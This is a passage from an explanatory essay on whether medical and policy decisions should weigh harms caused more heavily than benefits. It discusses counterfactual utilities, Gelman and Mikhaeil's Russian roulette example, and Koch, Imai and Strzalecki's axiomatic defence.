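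The harm-averse doctor can therefore reach a decision more often than her critics suggest, but in both cases it is the decision that the recovery rates already supported. She could justify withholding the treatment from everyone only if the data proved a substantial probability of harm. By Sarvet and Stensrud's theorem, the data can prove this only if the treatment lowers the recovery rate among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. If the overall effect is positive, she can then treat only the other group, and more patients will recover than if she treats nobody.

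Watson and Beckers also note that, if chance affects recovery, some of the "harm" is just bad luck. If chance affects recovery independently with and without treatment, even a useless treatment, with a 50% recovery rate either way, counts as harming a quarter of patients.

### Two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil turn this point into an objection. A player of Russian roulette has to fire one of two revolvers at himself, each loaded with a single bullet. His present gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven. If the two guns are independent, there are four possibilities:

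| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He survives | He survives | 30/42 |
| He dies | He survives | 6/42 |
| He survives | He dies | 5/42 |
| He dies | He dies | 1/42 |

Changing guns lowers the player's risk of death from 7 in 42 to 6 in 42. On average, out of every 42 players who change, 6 survive who would have died and 5 die who would have survived. If a death the change causes counts w times as much as one it prevents, the change is worth (6 − 5w)/42, which is negative when w is above 1.2. Gelman and Mikhaeil give half a point for a life saved and subtract a full point for a life lost, which makes the change worth −1/21. By this scoring, the player should keep the more dangerous gun, which they call a nonsensical result.

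By the same reasoning, a player who starts with the seven-chamber gun should keep it, since changing would save 5 players in 42 and kill 6. So what he should do depends on which gun counts as the default, and also on the assumption that the two guns' outcomes are independent. If one hidden number decided his fate with both guns, changing to the seven-chamber gun would save 1 player in 42 and kill nobody, so he should change whatever the weight.

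Gelman and Mikhaeil could avoid the problem by dropping the extra weight on harm, but they want to keep it for cases in which it makes sense. They instead use stochastic potential outcomes, which reverses the order of the calculation. With fixed outcomes, one values each of the four fates, including the penalty for a death that the change causes, and then averages. With stochastic outcomes, one first averages over the spin of the cylinder, which gives every player a 5/6 chance of survival with the old gun and a 6/7 chance with the new one, and then values the change at 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. Every player's chance improves, so the penalty never applies and the value is positive.

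Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite. The current antidote saves everyone except the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one saves everyone except the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition, and the doctor can't test for either. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but each patient's survival now depends on a lasting trait. Here they treat each patient's potential outcomes as fixed, so a harm-averse doctor stays with the current antidote even though more people die with it. They accept that someone may reasonably want this.

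The presence of chance cannot be the whole criterion. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but nothing relevant distinguishes those who stay from those who go, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcomes as chances. Anyone who uses their method has to judge which differences between people matter.

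### An axiomatic defence

Gelman and Mikhaeil also say that such utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that a person maximises the average of some utility exactly when her preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, she prefers P to R.
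- *Independence*: if she prefers P to Q, she still does after someone mixes each with the same chance of a third gamble R.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.

In 2026, Benedikt Koch, Kosuke Imai and Tomasz Strzalecki replied with *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply the four conditions to gambles whose results specify the treatment given and every potential outcome, so "died, but would have survived untreated" and "died, and would have died anyway" are different results. The old theorem then applies unchanged, and any utility that depends on counterfactual outcomes meets the conditions.

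Further conditions single out narrower classes of utility. If a person is indifferent to the outcomes that did not occur, her utility is an ordinary one. If she cares about those outcomes but not about how they combine with the actual one in the same patient, her utility is a sum of terms that each contain one potential outcome, so a trial can determine its average. With two treatments, such a utility leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility, but with three or more it may not.

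Critics had also charged that such preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose that three treatments lead to these health scores, each with probability 1/3:

| Treatment | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

If the outcomes are independent, the probability that a patient would do better on A than on B is 5/9, and it is also 5/9 for B over C and for C over A. Someone who always prefers the treatment that would probably do better therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki answer that these are three separate decisions, each with its own pair of potential outcomes, so the preferences do not conflict. Evaluating all three treatments together with a single utility also removes the cycle, but then the choice between A and B may depend on how the patient would have done on C, even when C is not on offer.

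The theorem shows that harm-averse preferences can be consistent, but almost any pattern of choices is consistent if one describes the results finely enough. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki therefore also argue that such preferences can be reasonable. They reuse the roulette numbers for a judge who must either release an arrested person or set cash bail. Without bail, 83% of people would avoid rearrest before trial, and with bail 86% would. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may prefer release.

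The judge's choice seems sensible, but it can be justified without counterfactual outcomes. Bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail. If the judge considers that burden even 3% as bad as a rearrest, release is also the better choice under an ordinary utility, because bail lowers the rearrest rate by only 2.4 points.

Their other example comes from experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. Most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern is a version of the *Allais paradox*. If winning nothing has a value of 0, explaining the first preference requires the value of $3,000 to be more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and explaining the second requires it to be less.

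A utility that includes regret explains both choices. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 can miss out on at most $1,000, while someone who gambles can miss out on $3,000. In the other experiment, choosing the smaller prize risks missing out on $4,000, while choosing the larger one risks missing out on only $3,000. A person who especially dislikes large regrets will therefore choose as most people did. This is good evidence that people care about what might have been, but it doesn't show that a doctor should care about it.

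### Problems with the remedy

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki think that stochastic potential outcomes are irrelevant, because their theorems hold whether each patient's outcomes are fixed or a matter of chance. In their view, Gelman and Mikhaeil get a different answer because they apply a utility defined only for survival and death to chances of survival.

There is more than one way to do that. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if the player survives with the old and the new gun, and 0 if he dies. One can write the value of changing guns as half a point if y₁ is larger and minus one point if y₀ is larger, or as

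0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁)

The version in words and the formula give the same value for each of the four fates. But with survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7, the new gun is preferable under the version in words, while the formula gives −1/21, which makes the old gun preferable. Gelman and Mikhaeil could reply that the formula multiplies the chances as if the guns were independent, and so brings back the counting of individual fates they meant to avoid.

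The remedy also eliminates the feature it was meant to preserve. In the roulette example, the new calculation favours whichever gun gives the better chance of survival, as an ordinary utility does. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that, under mild conditions, the new calculation agrees with an ordinary utility in every choice between two options.

They also show that the remedy can violate the independence condition. In their version, treating a population scores 0.5 if it raises the survival rate and 0 otherwise. A treatment that saves everyone scores 0.5, and one that kills everyone scores 0. But a treatment that saves 40% of people and kills 60% also scores 0, as if the 40% did not count. Gelman and Mikhaeil's scoring for the guns, which subtracts points for lost chances of survival, avoids this particular result because it gives −0.2 for the mixed population and −1 for the one in which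 everyone dies.

### How many people, or which people?

The dispute is partly about values and partly about whether a definite share of patients would recover only if untreated. If there is no such share, the weight w has nothing to multiply. Sarvet and Stensrud stress that patients will normally never learn whether treatment harmed them, so nobody can check how well a policy has done by this standard. They add that a government that adopts this standard imposes an "unverifiable metaphysics" on people who may not believe such groups exist.

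Whether the share of harmed patients exists could matter even to someone who cares only about the number of recoveries. In the running example, if the treatment harms 21% of patients, a test that perfectly identified them would raise the recovery rate from 49% to 70%. If it harms nobody, no test could raise the rate above 49%. Mueller and Pearl are therefore right that the probabilities of benefit and harm would help researchers decide whether to look for such a test.

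Even if everyone accepts the figure of 21%, they can still disagree about values. Dawid and Senn would still treat every patient, because they count each recovery equally. A harm-averse doctor can reject that ethical premise without making an arithmetic error, even if more patients die as a result. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki hold that statisticians should leave the choice of utility to the people who make the decision.

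The case for counting recoveries equally is strong when a patient decides for herself, because she doesn't know which group she is in and a 49% chance of recovery is better than a 21% chance. Sarvet and Stensrud add that medical ethics already works this way. Doctors may use either of two treatments that do equally well in trials, even though some patients would have recovered only on the other one, and nobody regards this as a breach of the duty to do no harm.

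The case for giving harm extra weight is stronger when an authority acts on people without their consent, as in bail decisions. Gelman and Mikhaeil mention that a policy that saves more lives by reassigning risks can reduce people's control over their own lives. Someone who shares this concern but rejects counterfactual outcomes can subtract a fixed penalty for each person the authority acts on. In the running example, if a recovery is worth 100 points, a penalty above 28 points would rule out imposing the treatment. That calculation needs only the 49% and the 21%, but it subtracts the same amount for a person the treatment cures as for one it harms.
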